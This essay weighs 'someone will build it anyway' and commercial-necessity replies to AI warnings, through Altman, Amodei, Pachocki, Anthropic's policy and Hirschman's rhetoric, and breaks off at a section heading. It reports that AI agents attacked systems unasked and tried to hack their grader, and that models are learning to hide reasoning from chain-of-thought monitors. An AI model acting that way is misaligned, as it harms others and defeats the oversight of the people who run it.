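# "Someone Will Build It Anyway": Inevitability and Commercial Necessity as Replies to Technology Warnings

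## What are the three replies, and what would make each one true?

When someone warns that a technology is dangerous, its builders often reply with one of three claims. The inevitability claim is that someone will build the technology whatever any particular person, company or government decides. The replacement claim is that if one developer holds back, another will do what it would have done. The commercial-necessity claim is that a firm must sell a product, or refuse a safety rule, because the firm or its safety work could not otherwise survive. Companies in older industries made such claims about their products, and AI companies make them now.

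Most of the AI companies discussed here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Both outside critics and the people who run these companies have warned about their work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists the main dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): people could lose control of AI systems, criminals or terrorists could use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and AI could seriously disrupt the economy. Losing control means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot reliably stop it. Amodei's example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to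 hack the program that was grading them. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

Suppose a company called Marlow has trained an AI model that finds security flaws in software. A former employee warns that criminals will use it to break into hospital computers and asks Marlow not to release it. Marlow's chief executive could reply in three ways. The inevitability claim is that models like this are coming whatever anyone decides. The replacement claim is that a competitor will release one next month if Marlow does not. The commercial-necessity claim is that income from the model pays for the team that makes Marlow's other models safe. Marlow would also be making the commercial-necessity claim if it told a legislature that six months of compulsory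 testing would bankrupt it.

Marlow can give any of these answers while agreeing with every word of the warning. Real developers do agree with much of it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and explains why the company builds it. ABC News's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (September 2026) reported that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both thought AI development needed to slow down. By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) disputes the danger. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Someone persuaded by it has no need to say that a superintelligence is coming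 anyway.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

"Someone will build it anyway" can mean that someone will build the technology eventually, that someone will build it soon, that others will build it on much the same schedule if this firm stops, or that those others will build it no more safely than this firm would. People who use the phrase rarely say which they mean, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for the next.

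The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a careful version of the claim about "some time". As the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises it, people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. The conjecture gives no date. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find a similar division among people who expect AI to transform society. Holders of what they call the "strong" view, such as the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1983, think the transformation is certain, while holders of the "weak" view think it is likely. Bostrom holds the weak view, since his forecast depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, being technically feasible. Only the strong view supports the word "inevitable"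 in its ordinary sense.

People can agree that a technology is coming and still disagree about when. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal extraction, calculated in 1909 that the curve of technological progress would become vertical by 2025 or earlier. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, starting from the growth of computing power, puts a comparable moment in the mid-2040s. A twenty-year difference matters to someone deciding whether a delay is worthwhile. The essay *On Inevitability* (2026) suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that a speaker who means "within five years" has to say so. Without the number, the essay points out, the word covers the entire future, in which almost anything will happen. Knowing that something will happen eventually doesn't give anyone a reason to do it now.

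Even a sound forecast that the technology will arrive soon does not show that others would build it if one firm stopped. Most forecasts assume that every current developer continues, including the one quoting the forecast. If Marlow leads its field by several years, "this will exist by next spring" may be true only because Marlow is building it. Askell and colleagues put the point as a condition, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", and "regardless" has to mean regardless of what Anthropic itself does.

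The claim about safety compares developers, and speakers tend to make it without arguing for it. In Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, Garrison Lovely reports that people inside AI companies reason that if they don't do it, someone else will, "less responsibly, of course". An essay in TIME describes the same fear, usually about a reckless laboratory in China. The case for going ahead depends on whether the rival would be less careful, about as careful, or more careful.

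Suppose that no other company has enough computers to train a model like Marlow's, but computers are getting cheaper, and in fifteen years a university will train one and show its results only to the software makers whose flaws it has found. Then someone will eventually build the model, but no one will build it soon if Marlow stops, no one is waiting to take Marlow's place, and the eventual builder would be safer. If Marlow stopped, hospitals would have fifteen years to repair their systems, and the eventual release would be more careful. The chief executive who said "these models are coming" would be right, but that would not be a reason to release one.

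### What each reply assumes

Each reply rests on a factual, a strategic and a moral premise. The factual premise is about what will happen if the firm acts and what will happen if it doesn't, and the difference is the action's counterfactual effect. The strategic premise is about which course of action would reduce the danger most, given those facts. The moral premise is that the firm is morally permitted to take that course.

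| Reply | Factual premise | Strategic premise | Moral premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitability claim | Someone will build the technology at about the same time, whatever any company or government decides | Preparing for the technology does more good than trying to prevent or delay it | Nobody does wrong by helping to build what nobody could have prevented |
| Replacement claim | If this developer stops, another will do the same thing about as soon and no more safely | The developer can reduce the danger more by taking part than by leaving | A developer may do a dangerous thing if the outcome would be no better without it |
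| Commercial-necessity claim | Without the sale, or under the rule, the firm or its safety work could not survive | The safety work that the income pays for removes more danger than the product adds | A firm may expose other people to a danger in order to pay for work against it |

Evidence on the inevitability claim includes how many organisations can build the technology, what materials they need, and how governments have fared when they tried to stop other technologies. It also matters whether technology follows a course of its own, as technological determinists hold. *On Inevitability* argues that AI is a poor candidate for inevitability because it counts only two frontier companies, both in one city, and each must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance slightly. A looser count would include Google DeepMind and Meta, whose employees are among the 1,171 frontier AI company staff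 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But even five or six companies would be a short list, and all of them depend on the same scarce chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, regards this reliance on one supply chain as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to slow development.

The inevitability claim is often a forecast about politics, and evidence that people *could* stop doesn't show that they will. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal on the experts who want a pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." He may well have been right, but that depends on what legislators do, which the physics of computing doesn't determine.

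The factual premise of the replacement claim needs narrower evidence: how many months behind the nearest rival is, whether that rival has the staff and chips to take over the abandoned work, and how its safety record compares. Rivals may replace only part of what a firm withdraws, so economists would look for a substitution rate. Evidence on the commercial-necessity claim would come from a firm's accounts, from what grants or public money could pay for instead, and from what happened to companies that had to obey rules they had predicted would ruin them. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because it allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. An outsider could check the research part against a budget, but influence is much harder to measure.

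Someone can accept all the facts and still draw a different conclusion about strategy. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) imagines a person who fears that somebody will build a machine that seizes control of the world and destroys humanity. That fear could lead the person to build another machine that takes over sooner without the destruction, or to try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while it remains unclear how dangerous they are. The choice depends partly on what people would do with extra time, which can change. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026, Amodei had come to believe that an extra year or two, spent on research into making models safe, could greatly reduce the risk.

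Measurement will not settle the moral premise. Carlsmith lists several reasons a developer might drop out of a race that others will continue, including a decision that destroying humanity oneself is unacceptable even if someone else is going to do it. A person who reasons this way can accept that the replacement claim is true and still think it is no excuse. Askell and colleagues accept that competition shapes what Anthropic does, but write that the company takes full responsibility for its actions regardless.

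### Holding back alone and holding back together

Unilateral restraint means holding back without any promise that rivals will do the same, while coordinated restraint means holding back under an agreement or law that also binds them. A reply can be correct about one and wrong about the other. If five companies are racing and any one of them could fill a gap within weeks, the replacement claim is true of each company individually, but that gives no reason to think a law covering all five would fail. Similarly, a testing rule that would lose Marlow its customers if Marlow alone obeyed it might cost Marlow little if every competitor had to wait as long. The inevitability claim is the broadest of the three because it covers governments too, so it is true only if even coordinated restraint would fail.

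Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, is built around this distinction. If one developer paused while others pressed on, the policy warns, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what the whole industry ought to do, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, notes that the company dropped an earlier commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections. Some promises remain, and they depend on competitors. Anthropic undertakes to delay a model above a certain level of capability if it has clear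 evidence that nobody else will soon have one, in which case the replacement claim is no reason to hurry. It would delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Carlsmith uses invented numbers to illustrate how the best choice can depend on what the other side does. Two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or go slowly. If your country gets there first by rushing, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent. If the other country does, it is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, it is 10 per cent. When the other country is certain to rush, rushing lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent, and you may also prefer the world that your own side would run. When it is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. So this need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does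 better by defecting whatever the other does. If avoiding extinction matters enough to both sides, each does best by matching the other. Carlsmith also allows for a case in which one side does not believe in the danger and rushes whatever the other does. The replacement claim is then true of that side, and an agreement is hard to get.

How wide the coordination has to be depends on who might build the technology instead. Amodei's proposals range from a step Anthropic is taking alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to common limits among companies in democratic countries and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. *Pacing the Frontier* describes both companies and countries as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asks the US government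 to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing together. A national law answers the replacement claim only when the feared replacement is a company in the same country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that if a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, preventing one requires worldwide enforcement.

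## What have AI developers said, and how has it changed?

### Altman's email of 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If AI was "going to happen anyway", he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", and that December the two of them and several researchers founded OpenAI. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints them.

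Altman's question covers all of humanity and has no time limit, so answering "no" means only that somebody will develop AI eventually. His next step concerns who develops it first, which matters only if the technology is near enough for people alive in 2015 to compete over it. Altman gave no date. He also did not consider any option between stopping AI for ever and letting it develop at its own speed. Yet he clearly believed that governments could affect how it developed, because he promised that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation".

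Altman did not explain why Google should not be first, but a likely reason appears in an email that two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sent to him and Musk in September 2017. They reminded Musk of his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship", and said they shared it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) They also warned Musk that the company structure then under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Little more than two years after Altman proposed a rival to Google, two of the rival's founders feared that it might produce the outcome they wanted to prevent. Altman's argument depended on the rival being better than Google, and in 2015 he could only guess that it would be.

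He also left out the effect on Google. A second well-funded laboratory might make Google hurry, leaving everybody less time to deal with the dangers. He thought the project could hire many of the fifty or so best people in the field. If fifty people mattered that much, whoever employed them could probably have slowed the field for some years, until others learned the work.

When a company says that someone else will build a technology, it is usually defending its own continued work on it. Altman instead treated the belief that nobody could stop AI as a reason to start building it. He and Musk had no AI laboratory to give up, and they could have stayed out, paid for safety research or pressed for laws. Altman did not compare his proposal with any of these options.

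### The January 2026 essay

Altman gave no grounds for his "almost definitely not". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable" and gave two reasons.

One reason he gave is that the method for building powerful AI is simple. He wrote that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power, and that its creation was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. If one company does not build it, he argued, others will do so "nearly as fast". The other reason is that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, whether by agreement or by law, because AI is worth too much to them economically and militarily and nobody has a way to enforce a deal.

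The simple recipe is a reason against one company stopping alone, and the authoritarian states are a reason against all the democracies stopping together. These two reasons cover most of what a worried person might propose. But groups that know the recipe also need computers, and Amodei's own policy depends on that. He wanted democratic countries to deny autocracies chips and the machines that make chips, which would hold the autocracies back for a few years. The democracies could then "spend" part of that time on building AI more carefully, under a common legal framework for their companies. If withholding chips can delay a country as large as China by years, the invention of the transistor at most guaranteed that powerful AI would arrive one day, and did not determine when.

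Amodei described this plan as a path to "a slight moderation" and was pessimistic about even that. American policymakers had largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation. He blamed the money at stake, which he put at trillions of dollars a year. He called this "the trap": AI is so great a prize that civilisation can hardly restrain it at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* singled this out as the essay's bleakest passage. But this obstacle is political, and political obstacles can shrink when voters or legislators become frightened enough.

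The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay was entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and work. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei had discussed a common argument against American AI laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He called the argument "absolutely correct", but suggested that a country with a two-year lead might use six months of it to make its systems safe.

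In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper that imagined two versions of 2028 and put American advantage ahead of talks. The company expected to have the best chance of engaging China on safety in the version where the United States had tightened its chip controls and kept its lead. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused the company and Amodei of holding such beliefs on faith and being unwilling to consider evidence against them. Some of that criticism applies to the January essay. Amodei based his forecast that autocracies would never agree to stop on what they stand to gain from AI, without weighing what they stand to lose if AI escapes everyone's control, including their own.

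### From the July letter to the September essay

By the summer, some of the same people were asking for the means to slow AI development, which Amodei had called untenable. Amodei signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The letter says that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that society might need "the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to use such an option. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. It says governments should begin work on those tools, although in January Amodei had treated the lack of an enforcement mechanism as a reason to give up on the idea.

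Several signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally and that survival therefore depended on coordination. John Schulman of Thinking Machines thought the letter would help people in the field know that others also saw a possible need for coordination. He wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

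Pachocki (2026) went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI has monitored its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out for itself before it answers. The company avoided rewarding or punishing models for what they wrote there, so that they would have no incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. Their private reasoning was also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise.

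He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This goes further than the 2015 email or the January essay because it allows that one company might hold back without waiting for the rest. But OpenAI would decide for itself when this was needed.

Pachocki also used the older reasoning elsewhere in the essay. He did not think that greatly accelerating AI research was the right thing for researchers to do collectively, especially in the short term. But OpenAI was directing its own research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". A company can consistently hold both views if it thinks its rivals will go ahead regardless. But if every company thinks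 this, they will all accelerate even though none of them recommends it. Pachocki saw the need for defences against other people's dangerous AI as the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. By then "pacing" was the accepted word for deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without stopping development, and Amodei specified that it did not mean halting training or technical progress. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, chiefly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He did not regard the attack as one company's failure, since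 similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order: evaluators inside each frontier developer, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic is taking the evaluator step by itself. This step does not directly slow anything down, but it would let rivals and governments check a later promise to slow down, which competitors would otherwise have little reason to believe.

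Amodei argued that a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one, would have taught researchers too little about the dangers of AI because the models were so weak. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he described current models as "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong.

In January he argued that a slowdown was impossible, but here he says that an early one would have been useless. The new argument is fairly convincing for laboratory research on alignment, which needs models capable of misbehaving in interesting ways, but less so for the political half of the problem. In 2023, diplomats and engineers could have worked on tools to verify an agreement between countries, whatever that year's models could do. In July 2026, the signatories of the employee letter were still asking for that work to start.

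The other companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Musk, who had by then founded the AI company xAI, as posting "Dario is right" in support of a slower pace. Altman, who in 2015 had wanted to make sure that Google did not develop advanced AI first, told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory, had spoken up earlier. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Stephanie Chan of Google named him among the AI leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

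### "The Chinese won't pause"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given the US government's answer on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

Bessent's first remark applies the replacement claim to countries, and it is an objection to the United States stopping alone. It works against an agreement that also bound China only if China would refuse to sign or would cheat, and Bessent only predicted that China would not pause. His other remark goes much further. If nothing else matters once China is ahead, then no risk of losing control of American AI could justify falling behind. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled system would be as bad for Americans as a Chinese lead cannot accept that conclusion.

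Amodei accepted part of this, agreeing with Bessent in a later passage of the September essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world (quoted in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard, 2026). He argued that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, if they survived, could dominate the democracies militarily. He therefore thought the democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead.

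Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to be ahead. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while the other uses AI in more of its factories and hospitals. A lead might also disappear with the next model release. This makes Amodei's rule hard to apply, because a government that cannot measure its lead cannot tell how much of it is safe to give up.

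In a sequel published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they can't. The second and third are reasons not to want a halt. Only the first bears on whether a halt is possible, and it counts more against a halt without authoritarian states than against one that includes them.

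Amodei's second essay proposes more than his first. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei shares Bessent's fear of a Chinese lead, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

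China's first reaction gave some support to Bessent's prediction. In September China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. One might expect that reaction from a government whose rivals propose to slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead, while also denying it chips. We can infer little from it about how China would treat an offer that gave it more. By November Amodei had applauded American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

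### Critics of the developers

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the developers' new position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the inevitability claim: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that technologies follow the money and that regulation changes where the money is. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, a sale Amodei was not worried enough to delay. He also objects that Amodei's proposals would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

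Karpf's most specific objection concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can fine the banks. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who works inside Anthropic, with the same skills as its staff but a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there.

The November essay answers some of this by asking for legislation that a company seeking only to regulate itself would not want. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the law.

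Axios quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, as saying that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If a developer says it can slow down only if the law also binds its rivals, and then lobbies against such a law, it helps preserve the lack of limits on rivals that it uses as its excuse.

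Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but doubts Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls that strategy a "race to the top," in which Anthropic competes at the frontier, shows that careful practices are possible, and so pushes others to adopt them. He claims that this makes the overall risk lower than it would be without Anthropic, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that even the best current practices are badly inadequate, so getting others to copy them doesn't justify encouraging them to race. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei partly agrees but thinks the effect would be weaker.

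Some employees had lost patience by then. On the day of Bessent's remarks, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

### Did the developers refute themselves?

In September 2026, Amodei contradicted one part of his January position. In January he had called even a substantial slowing untenable, but eight months later he called for slowing and hoped that it might buy "even an extra year or two". He had also thought in January that AI more capable than any human being might be only one to two years away. On that estimate, another year or two would roughly double the wait, which is more than a slight moderation.

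Amodei has kept most of his January claim. He still thinks that a halt is out of reach and that authoritarian states limit what the democracies can do. His method is also unchanged, since he had already talked in the ChinaTalk interview about using part of a lead for safety. But he has narrowed the claim. In January he held that nobody could stop AI or slow it much, and he now holds that the democracies can slow it by as much as they are ahead.

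However, Amodei's reasons for the change are odd if his January claim was about what is possible. Faster progress and a frightening incident make a slowdown more desirable, but they don't make AI harder to build or China more trustworthy. If a slowdown was impossible in January, greater danger could have made it possible by September only by changing what companies and governments were willing to do, which is probably what happened. Part of what Amodei had presented in January as a fact about the technology was a forecast about people's willingness to act, including his own, and that forecast was out of date within eight months.

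None of the developers has yet acted on the September declarations, and Altman said only that OpenAI was considering slowing down. The declarations are good evidence that leading developers no longer regard slowing down as absurd, but weak evidence that any of them will do it if it requires a real sacrifice. The January claim would be far more doubtful than it is now if one of these companies held back a model for months and no competitor released an equal one in the meantime.

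## How does a safety objection become a question of strategy?

The former employee objected that criminals would use Marlow's model to break into hospital computers. A direct answer has to cover how well the model finds flaws, how quickly hospitals can repair them, and whether Marlow can keep criminals from using it. If the answers are bad enough, Marlow should not release the model.

The chief executive can reply instead that a competitor will release a similar model next month. Anyone who accepts this starts to take such models as given, and the discussion moves on to whether the world would be better off with Marlow's model or the competitor's. Once the question changes from "Is this safe enough to build?" to "Who should build it first?", "nobody" is no longer an available answer. People have to pick the least bad candidate, even if all of them are reckless.

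The burden of proof also moves from Marlow, which at first had to show that its model was safe enough, to the employee, who now has to show that the world would be safer if Marlow held back. To do that, the employee needs to know when the competitor will release its model, how good that model's safeguards are and what the competitor would do if Marlow left the market. Marlow may not know these things either, but it goes ahead as long as they remain unknown.

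### Hirschman's three arguments

The economist Albert Hirschman found similar manoeuvres in two centuries of political argument. His lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which grew into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), examines opposition to civil rights after the French Revolution, to wider voting rights in the nineteenth century, and to the welfare state in the twentieth. Because public opinion tended to favour the reformers' aims, opponents usually endorsed the aim and argued that the proposed action would not achieve it. AI developers argue in the same way when they agree that AI is dangerous and then explain why holding back would not help.

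Futility is one of the three kinds of argument against reform that Hirschman identified. It holds that a reform will change nothing important. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, made an argument of this kind when he told the Senate that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". The claim that a technology is inevitable is a futility argument against every attempt to stop it.

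The perversity argument is that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want. Anthropic uses it in arguing that the world could be less safe if a careful developer paused alone. The replacement claim is a perversity argument if the replacement would be more dangerous, and a futility argument if it would be just as dangerous.

The jeopardy argument is that a reform, even a desirable one, would endanger something valuable. Hirschman meant that a new reform might undo earlier ones, but *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) uses the term for threats to any other goal, such as economic growth. Dally also made this kind of argument when he asked senators to weigh national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". The commercial-necessity claim is usually a jeopardy argument in which the firm or its safety research is at risk.

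Hirschman pointed out that it is hard to argue futility and perversity together, because a reform that has no effect cannot also backfire, so different critics usually make the two arguments. A developer who says that its pause would change nothing and would also make things worse has to explain how both can be true. They can both be true if the technology would arrive just as soon but a less careful rival would build it. The developer then needs evidence that the rival is less careful.

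Putting an argument into one of these classes does not refute it. Hirschman noted that people of any political persuasion argue this way when they are out of power. Looking back on the book in The American Prospect, he advised reformers to take the three arguments seriously, because opponents are good at spotting the real dangers in a proposal. He also warned reformers against claiming that history is on their side, and against claiming that disaster will follow unless everyone adopts their plan. The second warning seems to apply to people who sound the alarm about AI, but Hirschman was thinking of "some imaginary disaster", and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether the disaster is imaginary.

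### Managers who had no choice

Futility arguments are easier to examine in ordinary business, where it is usually clear that the managers had a choice. *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) examines what executives said in public about two American mergers. The internet company Qwest bought the telephone company US West for $40 billion, and the internet provider AOL bought the media group Time Warner. The study draws on nearly 250 news articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches and press releases.

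Analysts objected that Qwest and US West had incompatible technologies and cultures, and opponents of the AOL deal feared that it would reduce competition. The executives replied by talking about the future of technology. A Qwest board member said that nobody could change fibre optics and "we might as well use it to our advantage". But Qwest did not have to buy US West, even if fibre optics were bound to spread.

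The heads of AOL and Time Warner said that televisions, computers and telephones were already converging, and that this convergence needed a combined AOL and Time Warner. Leonardi and Jackson call this a curious argument, and it contradicts itself in the same way as arguing futility and perversity together. If the convergence depended on the merger, it was not inevitable, because regulators could have stopped it by blocking the merger.

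They call the effect of such talk "discursive closure", the suppression of a conflict by describing the situation so that opponents have nothing to oppose. Someone can object to a merger because it would raise prices or enrich the executives, but it is hard to object to a merger that is presented as the inevitable future. Leonardi (2008) later made the more general point, in *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management*, that talk of inevitability makes the relationship between a technology and a culture look settled when it is open.

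In *Technological Grounding* (2009), Leonardi and Jackson returned to the Qwest merger and interviewed the company's public relations staff. They found that Qwest's leaders had also used its technology to justify replacing US West's culture with their own. Shortly after its first anniversary, the merged company reported a loss of $3.3 billion, and by the end of 2001 it had cut nearly 12,800 jobs. The whole telecommunications industry was collapsing at the time, so the loss does not prove that the analysts were right about the merger. Still, the executives should have answered the analysts' objections by discussing the two companies, but they had talked about the internet instead.

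These studies record what executives said but not whether anyone believed it, and two disputed mergers are not enough to show how often managers talk like this.

### What senators heard

Rachel Leach looked for the same kind of talk in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers six hearings on AI held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and sorted passages of about three lines from their statements into themes. Technology companies, and then senators, repeatedly expressed three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the service of American values.

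At the first hearing, Altman contrasted giving people and institutions time "to come to grips with this technology" with building a super-powerful system in secret and then dropping it "on the world all at once". Gradual release may well be safer. But OpenAI builds the system in both cases, so the comparison doesn't address whether it should.

The clearest sign that senators took up the companies' account is in how they described AI's benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification. The evidence that senators got the idea of inevitability from the companies is weaker. Senator Cory Booker, like Dally, said that nobody could put the genie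 back in the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally did not testify until the third. Booker may have picked up the idea from the industry elsewhere, or he may simply have thought it was true.

Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen because, he said, AI had become a gold rush in which "there are no rules". This is an odd reason for a senator to give, since senators can make rules. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to think that legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen. This goes too far, because Blumenthal was talking about a pause. He had not given up on regulating AI, and the subcommittee called its next hearing "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence".

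Leach also notices that witnesses described AI as impossible to stop, yet so fragile that strict rules would make it stagnate. Both can be true if the worry is that strict rules would make AI stagnate in America while other countries went on building it. The objection to strict rules is then that America would lose to those countries, which is an argument about strategy and does not address whether the technology is safe.

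*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) finds a similar shift in two 2024 essays about a future with advanced AI, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett identifies four moves that both essays make. Each writer distances himself from AI hype and then makes very large predictions. He presents advanced AI as the next stage of human history, admits to risks without letting them change his conclusion, and describes a future that nobody can reach without companies like his own. Altman, for example, reduces decades of disputed research and investment to the words "deep learning worked", as if no one had decided anything. Barkett adds that both essays present continued suffering for the world's poor and sick as the consequence of not building AI, so critics have to justify delay before companies have to justify building.

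The weakest part of this analysis is its reading of Amodei. Barkett's main evidence that Amodei treats AI as inevitable is a passage in which Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". That passage is about political values and expressly stops short of claiming inevitability. A reader who counts every admission of risk as a rhetorical device could also find fault with any essay. Barkett partly addresses this problem by proposing to test whether the admission narrows any later claims. The same test is useful for company policies, where an admission of risk can change what the company does.

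### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

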